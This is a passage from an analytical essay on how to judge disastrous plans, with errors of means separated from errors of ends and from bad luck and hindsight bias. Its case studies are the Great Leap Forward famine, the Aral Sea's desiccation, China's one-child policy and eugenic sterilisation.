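Suppose the best estimate is 5%. Without an operator, the expected loss is $50,000 a year, half the cost of hiring one, so the city is right not to hire. If a flood comes anyway, the city loses $950,000 more than it expected, all of it through bad luck.

Suppose instead that the best estimate is 15%. The expected loss is then $150,000, so the city should have spent the $100,000. Failing to do so is an error of means that costs the city $50,000 a year in expectation. If a flood comes, the $850,000 of the loss beyond the expected $150,000 is still luck by this accounting, though a court would make the city pay for the whole flood. The city has made the same error in a year without a flood, but probably nobody notices. Collections of failures therefore leave out many bad decisions that happened to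 turn out well.

### Hindsight makes errors look obvious

We judge a failed plan after learning how it ended, which makes the result look more predictable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, tested this with students in Israel. They read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the true one, which was false for three of the groups.

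Students who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across six versions of the experiment, and the reported outcome looked more likely in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

He then asked 80 other students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the outcome. Knowing it still raised the probability they gave it by 9.2 points. Another 94 students guessed how people who didn't know the outcome had answered, which is close to what we do when we judge a planner. Knowing the outcome raised their guesses by 8.7 points.

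Knowing the result also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read that the British won found this highly relevant, while those who read that the Gurkhas won found it much less so. A warning in an old file can likewise seem more important once the reader knows how the plan turned out.

An experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski shows how hindsight affects blame. They gave 76 Stanford students the same evidence about whether a city should hire a drawbridge operator to guard against flooding, presented either as a planning meeting before the winter or as a trial after a flood. At the meeting, 24% wanted to hire the operator, while 57% of those at the trial held the city liable for not hiring him, although the judge told them to use only the information available when the city decided. The judge also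 warned some of the trial group about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events might have gone differently, but this made practically no difference.

It's less clear how large hindsight bias is. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication and two failures. In the successful one, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the second of Fischhoff's experiments with 431 Brazilians. They found no significant difference, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all the comparisons. The other failed replication, by Pinto (2024), may not be independent of this one, because both looked at depressive symptoms and reported their results in nearly the same words.

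People may also be able to partly correct for hindsight. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who first judged an outcome in hindsight gave it an average probability of 58.85%. When asked to judge it again as if they did not know what had happened, they lowered their estimate to 49.22%.

I'd still take the bias seriously when judging disasters, because the drawbridge trial resembles that task more closely than a short passage does. If the end was sound, hindsight leads us to attribute too much of the harm to errors of means, since we imagine a competent planner knowing things she couldn't have known, and so mistake some bad luck for incompetence. One safeguard is to write down, before giving a verdict, specific reasons why events might have gone differently. Kamin and Rachlinski note that the studies which reduced the bias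 made people do this, whereas their own jurors only had to think about it. Another safeguard is to give the evidence to someone who doesn't know what happened, though that is hard to arrange for a famous disaster.

### Uncertain alternatives

Even a judge without hindsight bias has to guess what a better plan would have achieved. Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021), in *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, point out that nobody can rerun history to check such a guess. As a substitute, they asked how much a change in the past would alter experts' beliefs about the present and future.

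One study interviewed 15 experts, sorted American opinion on China into four schools, and estimated what each school would forecast if the United States had acted differently. In one scenario, Washington pressed Taiwan more consistently to prepare its defences. For the school most worried about China, this lowered the estimated probability of a Chinese military attack within ten years only from 39% to 32%. Changing other supposed turning points also made little difference.

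Scoblic and colleagues call this a pilot, and the numbers are their own estimates of what the schools believe, so we can't use them to determine what would really have happened. Still, the estimates suggest that it can be a mistake to attribute a whole disaster to one clear blunder, because correcting the blunder might have changed very little.

A range therefore reflects what we know about V(a∗U) better than a single number. In the town that pursued test scores, I put it at 70. If we know only that it lay between 40 and 90, the means part could be anywhere from 30 to 80, and as it rises, the ends part falls from 60 to 10. The two parts are equal when V(a∗U) is 55, so to say which error was larger, we need only some confidence about whether it was above or below 55. If the evidence can't settle that, we should leave the question open.

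### What the planners knew

The best evidence of what planners knew is a document that reached them before the outcome, such as a dated forecast, the minutes of a meeting or a memo with a list of recipients. A warning that stayed inside another ministry doesn't show what they knew, but it may show what they could have known if they had a realistic way to get it. What they could have known matters more for the competence test. The same applies to scientific papers and to reports from places that had already tried the plan.

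Memoirs and later testimony are weaker evidence, even from honest people. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated the chances of various events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, just before he left. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to remember their estimates. They recalled giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened, and lower ones to events they thought hadn't.

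In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated outcomes as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning them, yet they remembered their expectations as closer to what happened than they had been. So a minister who says a disaster surprised him may still misremember his forecast.

Documents from the time record what people noticed, which may differ from what mattered. Scoblic and colleagues cite a study of cables that American diplomats sent to Washington in the 1970s. The diplomats often missed crucial developments and overrated events that turned out to matter little. If trained observers on the spot missed something, we should hesitate to say that a competent planner would have seen it.

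We also need to read the whole file, including the warnings that didn't come true. In the drawbridge case, a memorandum from the city's disaster commission mentioned flooding and recommended that the city consider a winter operator. After the flood, this looks like an unheeded warning, but the memorandum also listed car accidents and boat collisions, and the commission's chairman thought the engineer who testified about the flood risk was overzealous. Weather records showed dangerously high water in five of the previous sixty years, but the water never reached the height of the new bridge. A careful official could have read all of this and still put the chance of a flood below 10%.

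A file with no warnings in it is harder to interpret. Nobody may have foreseen the trouble, or people may have foreseen it and been afraid to write it down. If the planners had punished people for bringing bad news, they caused part of their own ignorance. That ignorance counts as an error of means, because a competent planner with the same end would have wanted to hear the bad news.

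## Applying the test to China's Great Leap Forward

The Great Leap Forward was the Chinese government's attempt to industrialise the country rapidly. It began on 1 January 1958 with an editorial in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, which set the goal of catching up with Britain in fifteen years and the United States in twenty to thirty. Mao Zedong, the party's chairman, also wanted to achieve communism before the Soviet Union did, according to the Association for Asian Studies' *China's Great Leap Forward*. The famine that followed, from 1959 to 1961, was the deadliest on record. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites three estimates of the deaths: 16.5 million by Ansley Coale in 1981, 30 million by Judith Banister in 1987 and 45 million by Frank Dikötter in 2010. Most of the dead lived in the countryside, and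 about 80% of the population worked in agriculture.

Before applying the competence test, we have to settle on an end. *China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang, 2001) quotes a July 1955 speech in which Mao argued that China couldn't complete its industrialisation unless farming made a leap from small plots and draught animals to large mechanised farms. Industry needed more grain and raw materials than the peasants were producing. By this account, collective farms were a means to industry, and industry was presumably a means to a strong and prosperous country. The planners were working towards rapid industrial growth, so we'll test that end first and prosperity second.

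### Why the harvests fell

Grain output fell by 15% in 1959 and by another 16% in 1960. To explain this, An and colleagues modelled a planner who is in a hurry to industrialise and believes that collective farming will greatly increase yields. Because he expects plenty of food, he moves workers from the fields to industry and has the state collect more grain from the countryside. The harvest then falls, partly because there are fewer farm workers and partly because the collectives are less productive. The state still collects its grain, so the peasants go hungry and do less work on the next crop, and the harvest falls again.

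Some evidence supported the planner's belief. Harvests had grown between 1953 and 1957 while the government was collectivising the farms, and in 1958 thousands of local officials competed to report spectacular yields. Acting on this belief, the government raised investment from 24.9% of national income in 1957 to 43.8% in 1959. In 1958 it also recruited 16.4 million rural workers to the cities, about twice the industrial workforce of 1957.

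An and colleagues then estimated how much each cause had contributed. They collected yearly figures for each province from published sources and a survey of local archives and agricultural experts. They used these to estimate a production function, an equation that relates the size of the harvest to what goes into it. Its variables included how well fed the farm workers were, how many resources the state had diverted from farming, the weather, and how many people ate in communal kitchens, which wasted food.

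| Cause | Share of the fall in grain output |
|---|---|
| Excessive procurement, which left workers underfed | 51.7% |
| Labour and other resources diverted from farming | 28.6% |
| Communal dining | 17.5% |
| Weather | 16.2% |
| Greater use of modern inputs, which offset part of the fall | −15.8% |

The size of the collectives and the peasants' loss of the right to leave them seem to have played a minor part. *The Great Leap Forward* (Li and Yang 2005), the later, published version of this work, attributes 61% of the fall to procurement and diversion together, compared with just over 80% in the 2001 version. Because the two versions differ so much, the individual shares can only be rough.

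The government blamed the weather and called the famine years the "three years of natural calamities". Bad weather is bad luck, but An and colleagues report that equally bad weather in the past had reduced the national harvest much less. The villages could have survived the weather if planners had left them some margin for a poor harvest.

### Why people starved when there was enough grain

A poor harvest doesn't explain the famine by itself. Meng and colleagues calculated that the rural population needed an average of 804 calories per person a day to stay alive, and 1,871 for heavy labour and healthy child development. After the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, about 2,329 calories per person a day remained in the countryside. Official figures may overstate the harvest, but the state would have had to take 73% of it, several times the recorded share, to push the average below survival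 level. The remaining grain must therefore have been badly distributed between places.

Meng and colleagues blame the way the government set its procurement quotas. The government estimated each region's harvest in advance from past production and took a larger share from regions it expected to produce more. If the harvest fell short, the quota stayed the same. The following example uses invented harvests for two provinces with equal populations.

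| Kilograms of grain per person | Fertile province | Poor province |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 300 | 180 |
| Quota, set to leave everyone 150 | 150 | 30 |
| Actual harvest, a quarter below expectations | 225 | 135 |
| Left after the state takes its quota | 75 | 105 |

A kilogram of grain has 3,587 calories by the researchers' figure, so 804 calories a day comes to about 82 kilograms a year. The two provinces have kept an average of 90 kilograms, which is enough, but people in the fertile province starve.

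In the famine years, and only then, death rates were higher in provinces that produced more food per person. Because officials had exaggerated their harvests, Meng and colleagues repeated the analysis with production estimated from weather, land and population. Using the 1990 census, they also found that fewer people born around the time of the famine had survived in counties with good conditions for growing grain. They estimate that the quota system explains 32–43% of the famine deaths.

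This was an error of means. The government meant to leave rural workers enough food to be productive, and starving the people on the best farmland did nothing for industry. Even if the Chinese state was too weak to learn about a bad harvest in time, a competent planner who knew this would have set lower quotas. The government later did so, keeping the procurement system largely unchanged but reducing its share of the harvest from almost 30% in 1960 to about 10% in 1965, and China had no further famine.

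### The sparrow campaign

In 1955 farmers told Mao that sparrows were eating their grain, and he added the birds to a list of four pests to eliminate, along with rats, flies and mosquitoes. In 1958 and 1959 people killed around two billion sparrows. They destroyed nests, shot the birds with slingshots, and banged pots to keep them in the air until they died of exhaustion. But sparrows also eat insects, which can make up 70–80% of a fledgling's diet.

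*Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates where sparrows lived before the killing began, because nobody had counted them. It uses recent sightings by birdwatchers to work out which environments suit sparrows, and gives each county a suitability score. It then uses local histories from 610 rural counties to compare how harvests changed in counties with higher and lower scores once the killing began.

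Before the campaign, harvests in the counties more suitable for sparrows had not been falling relative to the others. From 1958 to 1961, a county one standard deviation higher in suitability lost an additional 5.3% of its rice and 8.7% of its wheat. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground and are less exposed to locusts, did better in the more suitable counties. Extrapolating to the whole famine, Frank and colleagues attribute 19.6% of the lost crops and 1.95 million deaths, about 6.5% of the death toll, to the campaign. These totals assume that harm rises in proportion to the suitability score, and several of the year-by-year estimates are too imprecise to rule out no effect. We also can't add the 19.6% to the shares in An and colleagues' table, because they had no measure of insect damage and may have attributed some of the losses from killing sparrows to other causes.

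The state then made the losses worse by demanding more grain from the counties where the sparrows had disappeared. Frank and colleagues think it did this because it expected better harvests there. As late as 1960, the vice premier Tan Zhenlin claimed that yields were growing steadily and that the campaign had greatly reduced the damage from sparrows. Officials who knew the campaign had failed would have had little reason to plan on a surplus, so the higher quotas are fairly good evidence that the planners were sincere.

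The campaign against sparrows was an error of means, made despite a warning. An article on VoxDev argues that the campaign's logic "was not irrational on its face" and that the catastrophe came from failing to anticipate second-order effects. Mao failed to anticipate them, but Chinese biologists did. Zhu Xi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, pointed out that Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to get rid of sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of insects, and had to import sparrows to replace them. Zhu asked for more research before any decision, but Mao went ahead.

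### The warning at Lushan

By the spring of 1959, senior leaders could see that the reported harvests were false. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, travelled to Hunan, found conditions grave and concluded that officials had inflated the production figures. Chen Yun, one of the party's leading economic planners, went to Henan and found that the provincial officials didn't know what was happening in the villages. *The Great Famine*, a history of the period, records that neither visit led to a radical reassessment.

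In July the party's leaders met at Lushan, a mountain resort in southern China. Peng wrote Mao a private letter criticising the Leap. Mao circulated it among the delegates, denounced Peng, and removed him as defence minister. The party then began a campaign against "right opportunists", meaning people who shared Peng's doubts.

If Mao had accepted Peng's criticism in July 1959, he could have reduced the grain quotas before the state collected them around November. Instead, local officials learned that doubting the harvest figures could end their careers. Deaths peaked in the first months of 1960, when the villages ran out of the grain they had left. The government didn't begin a systematic response until that summer, after many of the victims had died.

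If Mao's end was industrial growth, silencing Peng was an error of means, because Mao needed true harvest figures to know how much labour and grain he could take from the countryside. But he may also have wanted to protect his own authority or the Leap itself.

Mao's reaction to a second warning a few months later suggests that he could accept a correction, at least when it concerned a method and left the Leap alone. In November 1959 Zhang Jinfu, party secretary of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sent him a report on the harms and benefits of sparrows. Mao read it, and the academy's scientists received copies and held two conferences about it. The following March he decided to stop the killing of sparrows and put bedbugs on the list of pests instead. The two cases also differ in that Peng was a powerful colleague who might have become a rival, whereas Zhang was asking only for a change in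 pest control.

### What ambitious officials added

The central government set the quotas, but provincial leaders had to fill them, and some were much more zealous than others. In a 2011 study, James Kai-Sing Kung and Shuo Chen tested whether ambition explained the difference. They compared provinces run by full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces run by alternate members, who ranked just below and had more to gain from a promotion. The alternates' provinces had an excess procurement ratio about 3% higher and roughly 1.1 more excess deaths per thousand people. Kung and Chen concluded that political rank accounted for about a sixth of the excess deaths.

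This result may be wrong. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (2023), an expression of concern from the editors of American Political Science Review, warns that the 2011 article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable. The possible errors include inaccurate descriptions of some statistical models and mistakes in compiling or calculating the indicators. The article's authors say the original data are no longer available, so nobody can simply rerun the analysis.

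*The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014) tested the idea again with a different method. It compared officials who had narrowly become full members with those who had narrowly missed full membership, assuming the two groups were otherwise alike, and again traced a difference in procurement to rank. This is better evidence than the first study, though Kung co-wrote that one too.

If Kung is right, ambition did harm by making officials better at following orders. A lazy official who collected half his quota would have left his villagers more to eat. If we treat meeting the quota as the end, the famine involved an error of ends, because more competent collection meant more deaths. It looks like an error of means only if we treat the end as the industrial growth that the grain was supposed to support. A provincial leader who took grain from hungry people to get a promotion was not acting on a well-intentioned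 plan, even if Mao was.

### Sorting the causes

This table classifies the main causes on the assumption that the end was rapid industrial growth.

| Cause | Kind of error | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs about yields | Means | The leaders could have sent people to weigh the harvest in a few counties before moving millions of workers. |
| Inflated reports | Means | Accurate figures would have helped the planners, but they rewarded exaggeration and punished doubt. |
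| Rigid quotas | Means | Starving farmers grew less grain for the cities. |
| Sparrow campaign | Means | The planners wanted bigger harvests and got smaller ones. |
| Steel targets | Means | The furnaces took workers from the harvest and often produced nothing of value. |
| Continued grain exports | Uncertain | It depends on what the leaders knew and when. |

Whether the steel targets were an error of means or of ends depends on what we take the end to be. To increase output, the government had people make iron and steel in small backyard furnaces, and much of the metal was useless, according to *Consequences of the Great Leap* (1987). If the end was more tonnes of steel, good furnaces would have solved that problem while still drawing labour away from the fields, so the resulting hunger would come from an error of ends. But the government wanted steel as a proxy for industrial strength,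 not for its own sake. A competent planner pursuing industrial strength would have taken the lost harvest into account, which makes the error one of means.

Exports are harder to classify because the answer depends on what leaders knew. China's grain exports rose from 1.9 million tons in 1957 to 4.1 million in 1959, partly to pay for industrial equipment and partly to repay Soviet loans. At 82 kilograms per person, the 1959 exports could have kept about 50 million people alive for a year if the grain had reached the right villages. Leaders who believed the harvest reports would have thought they were selling a surplus, which would be an error of means. But if they knew that people were starving and sold the grain anyway, they were accepting deaths in exchange for machinery, and better forecasting would not have changed their decision.

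### Ignorance or indifference

The disaster as a whole can be read as an error of means or an error of ends. On the first reading, the leaders wanted a prosperous country and were badly wrong about how to get one. Kung takes this view when he describes the Leap as a case of a dictator's "well-intended policies". On the second, they wanted rapid collectivised growth no matter how many people it harmed, which was the wrong goal. *Comparing the Soviet and Chinese Famines* (2016) supports the second reading by tracing both countries' famines to the same strategy of accelerated industrialisation at the expense of the rural economy and society.

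Much of the obvious evidence fits both readings. From the summer of 1960 the government sent recently recruited workers back to their villages, let peasants grow sweet potatoes for themselves, and abandoned many of its more extreme policies. A leader who cared about the peasants would have done this, but so would one who cared only about growth, because by then the Leap was failing as an industrial plan too. Grain output fell for three years, and industrial output began to fall after grain output did. An overview titled *Great Leap Forward* lists the period as one of only two between 1953 and 1976 in which the economy shrank.

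Even a ruthless planner would have prevented many of the deaths if he had been competent. Someone who valued peasants only as workers would still have wanted them strong enough to bring in the harvest. He would not have killed the sparrows or taken the most grain from the provinces with the largest shortfalls. The means part of the loss is therefore large on either reading.

To tell the readings apart, we have to look for choices where saving lives would have slowed industrial growth. One is how to treat people who couldn't work, since a planner who cared only about output would have had little reason to save them. Old people and young children did die at higher rates than adults of working age. But they are vulnerable in most famines, so we can't tell from the death rates whether anyone chose this outcome. Orders for communes to feed workers first would be much stronger evidence.

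*China's Agricultural Crisis and Famine of 1959–1961* (Yang, 2008), a survey of the research, names urban bias in food distribution and the shortage of grain as the famine's two main causes. When the government finally reduced urban rations, it usually kept them above subsistence. This suggests that it gave less weight to rural lives, or at least that it put industrial workers first. It could also mean that the leaders saw urban hunger firsthand but relied on false reports about the countryside.

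The government's most revealing choice may be how long it held on to its grain reserves. It ended the famine in 1961 by sending large amounts of grain to the countryside and importing more than it exported. This used up thirty million tons of stored grain, enough to feed more than 300 million people for a year at survival rations. If the leaders didn't understand how bad the famine was until the summer of 1960, ignorance explains part of the delay. But they began to respond that summer and didn't send grain on this scale until the following year. Comparing the contents and dates of reports to Mao with the orders that released or withheld the reserves would show how much of the delay was a choice.

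Collective farming in the communes may also have become an end in itself. The party had justified it as a way to raise productivity, but productivity collapsed during the Leap and stayed low, and China still kept collective farming until the late 1970s. If the leaders wanted it only for the harvests, they had good reason to drop it much sooner, as they dropped the communal kitchens. The system was also dangerous even without unusual mistakes. Families could not store their own grain, buy food privately or leave for another region, so they had nothing to fall back on when the state miscalculated. A more skilful government could have miscalculated less often, but families would have remained vulnerable for as long as collectivisation was part of the goal.

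The verdict therefore depends on which end we consider. If the end was a prosperous country and we judge by the interests of the people affected, the famine was an error of means. If the end was rapid collectivised growth, most of the famine was still an error of means, because mass starvation also damaged growth. The error of ends was the deaths that a well-informed government would still have accepted to protect its exports, cities and communes. We can't estimate how many there were without knowing what the leaders knew in the winter of 1959 and the year that followed.

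## Plans that met their targets and still did harm

The Great Leap Forward failed even as an industrial plan, so it's hard to tell how much harm its goals would have done if they had been pursued competently. Errors of ends are easier to see in plans that came close to achieving what their planners wanted. Three possible examples are Soviet irrigation around the Aral Sea, China's one-child policy, and the sterilisation of people whom American and Swedish officials thought unfit to be parents.

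### The Aral Sea

In 1960 the Aral Sea, a salt lake in the deserts of Soviet Central Asia, was the fourth largest lake in the world. The Amu Darya and Syr Darya rivers fed it, and the Soviet government wanted their water for crops, above all cotton. National Geographic's *A Soviet sea, killed by an obsession with 'white gold'* describes a drive for self-sufficiency in cotton that continued after the country became a net exporter in 1937. In 1954 work began on the Karakum Canal, which eventually carried water from the Amu Darya 1,300 kilometres into the desert.

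The plan for the Aral Sea basin worked if its end was more irrigated land. According to the geographer Philip Micklin's *Desiccation of the Aral Sea* (1988), the basin's irrigated area grew from 5 million hectares in 1960 to about 7.6 million in 1987. Over the same years the sea lost 40% of its area and 66% of its volume.

In the 1950s and 1960s, planners predicted that irrigation would greatly shrink the Aral Sea. A number of experts approved, because they expected a cubic metre of river water to earn far more when used for irrigation than when left to flow into the sea. They thought it both desirable and inevitable that the sea would end as a small brine lake, but they were badly wrong about the side effects.

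| Subject | What the experts expected | What Micklin reports |
|---|---|---|
| Salt | Fairly harmless salts would settle first, and a hard crust would later hold the toxic ones in place. | Toxic salts settled too, no crust formed, and wind carried off about 43 million tonnes of salt a year. |
| Exposed seabed | Some thought farmers could use it. | Hardly anything would grow there. |
| Climate | Nothing would change noticeably beyond the shore. | The growing season in the northern Amu Darya delta shortened by ten days on average. |

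The fishing industry belongs with the foreseen losses, since a brine lake would not be expected to support one. It landed 48,000 tonnes of fish in 1957 and supported about 60,000 jobs. By the early 1980s the commercial catch was zero.

Salt and dust did most of their damage on land. The largest plumes travelled 500 kilometres, and 60% of the big storms that Soviet scientists tracked by satellite blew towards the Amu Darya delta, an important farming area. The effect on health is less certain. Micklin notes that Soviet writers blamed worsening drinking water for increases in intestinal illness, especially in children, and in throat cancer. A few scientists had warned of serious harm before the sea dried out, but they also underestimated it.

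A 1983 Soviet study gives a rough breakdown of the harm. It estimated the yearly damage along the lower Amu Darya at 92.6 million rubles, 39% of it to fisheries and shipping. Most of the rest was damage to farming, hunting and living conditions, which the planners had largely dismissed.

The competence test here is whether better irrigation would have saved the sea. In the early 1980s, farms made effective use of only about 60% of the water they drew from the rivers, the lowest share in the Soviet Union. Micklin calculates that raising this share to 74–80% would have saved 23 to 30 cubic kilometres a year while irrigating the same land. Some of that water would never have reached the sea, because efficient fields also return less water to the rivers. Keeping the sea at its 1987 size would have taken about 30 cubic kilometres a year, and before 1960 it had received 55. Excellent irrigation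 could therefore have preserved a much smaller sea, provided the planners left the saved water in the rivers.

Between 1980 and 1987, Soviet farms in the Aral Sea basin cut their water use per hectare by about a quarter, but the irrigated area grew by 17%. Micklin thinks total consumption probably stayed about the same. In 1986 almost no river water reached the sea. Dry years were partly to blame, but in a later account, *The Aral Sea*, Micklin attributes the drying overwhelmingly to irrigation. In effect, the Soviet Union tested whether greater competence would prevent the harm. It improved the means but kept the end, and the sea went on shrinking.

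Ignorance cannot explain these later decisions either. According to EBSCO's *Supreme Soviet Declares the Aral Sea a Disaster Area*, a commission concluded in 1975 that irrigation at the existing level would reduce the sea to a small, very salty reservoir. The planners' hope of bringing water from Siberian rivers is a partial excuse, but they wanted that water mainly for more irrigation, and the government stopped the project in 1986.

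If the end was more irrigated land, the loss of the sea was an error of ends, judged by the interests of the people who depended on it. Some of the salt damage was still an error of means, because even a planner who cares only about crops wants to keep salt off them. The shorter growing season forced some cotton plantations in the delta to switch to rice.

If the end was a prosperous region, the whole failure was one of means, and its size is less clear. One Soviet article put the yearly losses around the sea at 1.5 to 2 billion rubles, without explaining the figure. That is roughly 580 to 770 rubles a year for each of the 2.6 million hectares added since 1960. If the new land earned more than this, the planners' trade still paid off in the terms they had used to justify it. EBSCO's account gives some reason to doubt that it did, since farmers have abandoned much of the land. But even a profitable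 trade would have given cotton growers an income by taking away fishermen's livelihood.

### China's one-child policy

In 1979 the Chinese government began to limit most couples to one child in order to keep the population to 1.2 billion in 2000. *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One-Child Policy* (Greenhalgh, 2003) describes the larger purpose as national wealth, power and global standing.

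The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traces China's one-child policy to Song Jian, a missile scientist. Song had trained in the Soviet Union and specialised in the control of machine systems, according to a *Science* review of her work reprinted in UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010). To project a population, a demographer starts with the number of people of each age, subtracts expected deaths, adds expected births, and repeats this for every year. A control engineer can also work backwards, choosing a target population and calculating the birth rate that would produce it. Greenhalgh told Marketplace (2010) that Song used the same formulas for people as for missiles and changed only the inputs.

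The inputs were poor because China had no reliable population data at the time. Song also adapted the work of the Club of Rome, which had warned in 1972 that economic and population growth would run into the limits of the earth's resources. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), Greenhalgh calls Song's changes to that work bold and arbitrary. Song's group concluded that the best population for China in about 2080 would be 700 million or less, and that reaching it would take closer to one child per woman than two. Even good formulas couldn't show that 700 million was the right number.

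The critic Liang Zhongtang objected in key meetings that many rural families found having only one child unthinkable. He proposed a limit of two, with late marriage and long gaps between births. Goodkind (2017), in *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions*, cites a 1985 calculation that Liang's plan could also have kept the population below 1.2 billion in 2000. If that was the planners' end, they could have reached it with a milder rule, and choosing the harsher one was an error of means. Liang's plan would not have been enough if their end was a population of 700 million.

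China's government came close to its population target for 2000. Goodkind's figures put the population that year at 1,251 million, about 4% above the target. But the policy of limiting births did great harm. In 1983 alone, doctors performed 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations, many of them under compulsion. Researchers have also linked the policy to China's surplus of boys.

It's much less clear that the one-child rule held the population down. Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015), in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, point out that births per woman fell from nearly six in 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 at the end of the decade, before the rule began. So at least 70% of the decline since 1970 came before the rule, mostly under a coercive campaign for "later, longer, fewer" births that usually allowed two children in cities and three in the countryside. After 1980, fertility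 fluctuated for most of a decade.

Chinese officials have claimed that the one-child policy prevented 400 million births. Whyte and colleagues call this "entirely bogus". The original calculation extended the slow decline in birth rates from 1950 to 1970 in a straight line and counted the gap between that line and the actual rates as prevented births. The result was 338 million for the years 1970 to 1998, and officials later raised the number to 400 million and moved the starting date to 1980. But birth rates also fell quickly in 16 other countries that had about the same birth rate as China in 1970 and no compulsory limits.

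Goodkind calculated what China's population would have been if its fertility had followed that of the same 16 countries. His result was higher than the official claim, even though critics of that claim had chosen the countries. Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng (2019), in *Assessing the impact of the "one-child policy" in China*, instead used a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of other countries. A computer chose the weights so that the average resembled China before the policy in fertility, income, schooling, life expectancy and other measures. They estimated the policy's effect as the difference between China and this average after 1979.

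| Estimate | What China is compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goodkind | The 16 countries | 520 million fewer people by 2015, including 400 million from the one-child era |
| Goodkind | Vietnam, which had a milder two-child policy | 360 million fewer people by 2015 from all birth limits since 1970 |
| Gietel-Basten and colleagues | A weighted average, mainly of India (37%), Jordan (21%) and Thailand (15%) | 85 million fewer people by the end of the 1970s from the earlier campaign |
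| Gietel-Basten and colleagues | A second weighted average, 75% of it South Korea | No significant effect from the one-child policy |

The two sides disagree mainly about what would have happened in the 1980s without the one-child rule. In *Formal comment on "Assessing the impact of the 'one-child policy' in China"*, Goodkind (2019) argues that fertility would have risen again, and he assumes a rise from 2.8 births per woman to 4. Women who had put off having children in the 1970s would have had them later, and the government had lowered the marriage age. The end of collective farming also made pregnancies harder to monitor and gave parents more reason to rely on children in old age. He also objects that South Korea was growing richer at a pace China wouldn't match for two decades, and that missing data excluded most high-fertility countries from the comparison.

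Goodkind is probably right that fertility would have risen somewhat. He estimates that nearly a quarter of Chinese women underwent sterilisation in the early 1980s, and it's hard to believe this made no difference to births. But he concedes that no other country provides a basis for judging how large the rebound would have been, and his figure of 400 million depends on its size. Without a rebound, that figure also includes births that a continued two-child limit would have prevented.

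The change in births after the government relaxed the limits doesn't settle the dispute. *The effect of gradually lifting the two-child policy on demographic changes* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found a small rise of 1.16 births per thousand people, while *Effect evaluation, prediction and response strategy analysis of China's birth policy adjustment* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) found no significant rise. Parents may want few children because the country has grown richer, or because a generation of one-child families has made small families seem normal.

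If the goal was a smaller population, whether the government erred in its means or its ends depends on which demographers are right. If Gietel-Basten and colleagues are right, the government forced millions of women into operations that had little effect on the population, which is an error of means. If Goodkind is right, the operations worked but harmed those women, which is an error of ends to the extent that no gentler method could have achieved the same result.

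For China's national wealth and power, the one-child policy was mostly an error of means, if it was an error at all. Goodkind thinks that having fewer children to support helped the economy grow. Whyte and colleagues point to rapid ageing, rising labour costs and the distorted sex ratio, and to China's neighbours, which reached low fertility through economic growth and voluntary family planning. The government has since begun trying to raise the birth rate. It announced a three-child policy in 2021, and *Only Children and Low Family Size Ideals* lists "baby bonuses" among its other attempts.

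### Compulsory sterilisation

Eugenics was a movement to improve the human population by influencing who had children. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and about thirty American states eventually had one. Doctors sterilised more than 60,000 people under these laws, many of them poor or living in institutions. Sweden sterilised about 63,000 people between 1935 and 1975. Many of them had asked for the operation, but others agreed because officials made it a condition of an abortion or of leaving an institution.

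Many supporters of compulsory sterilisation thought of it as public health. When the United States Supreme Court upheld Virginia's sterilisation law in 1927, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes compared the practice to compulsory vaccination. The case concerned Carrie Buck, a young woman whom the state considered mentally deficient, along with her mother and baby daughter. The daughter later made the honour roll.

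For the people it reached, the policy did what its authors wanted, since they had no more children. But it could do very little to reduce hereditary disorders, and geneticists had the means to show this from 1908, when G. H. Hardy and Wilhelm Weinberg published a simple rule. Consider a recessive disorder, which a person has only after inheriting a faulty copy of a gene from both parents. If a fraction q of all copies are faulty, then:

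- a fraction q² of people have the disorder
- a fraction 2q(1 − q) carry one faulty copy and are healthy

For a disorder that affects one person in 10,000, q is 0.01, so nearly 2% of the population are healthy carriers. They hold 99% of the faulty copies. If the state sterilises everyone who has the disorder before they have children, then after n generations q falls to:

q / (1 + nq)

After one generation, the disorder affects 0.98 people in 10,000 instead of one. Halving the number takes about 41 generations, or a thousand years. This calculation overstates the policy's effect, because it ignores new mutations and assumes that the people affected would otherwise have had as many children as everyone else. Most of the traits that worried eugenicists, such as poverty and low intelligence, also don't depend on a single gene.

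Some scientists said at the time that the eugenics movement's claims were weak. Lockhart and Satya-Murti (2024), in *Promoting early 20th century American eugenics under the guise of science*, name the biologist H. S. Jennings and the psychologist Horace Mann Bond among the sceptics. Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues (2026), in *Eugenics and the Genetics Society*, find that some early geneticists avidly supported eugenics while others openly opposed it.

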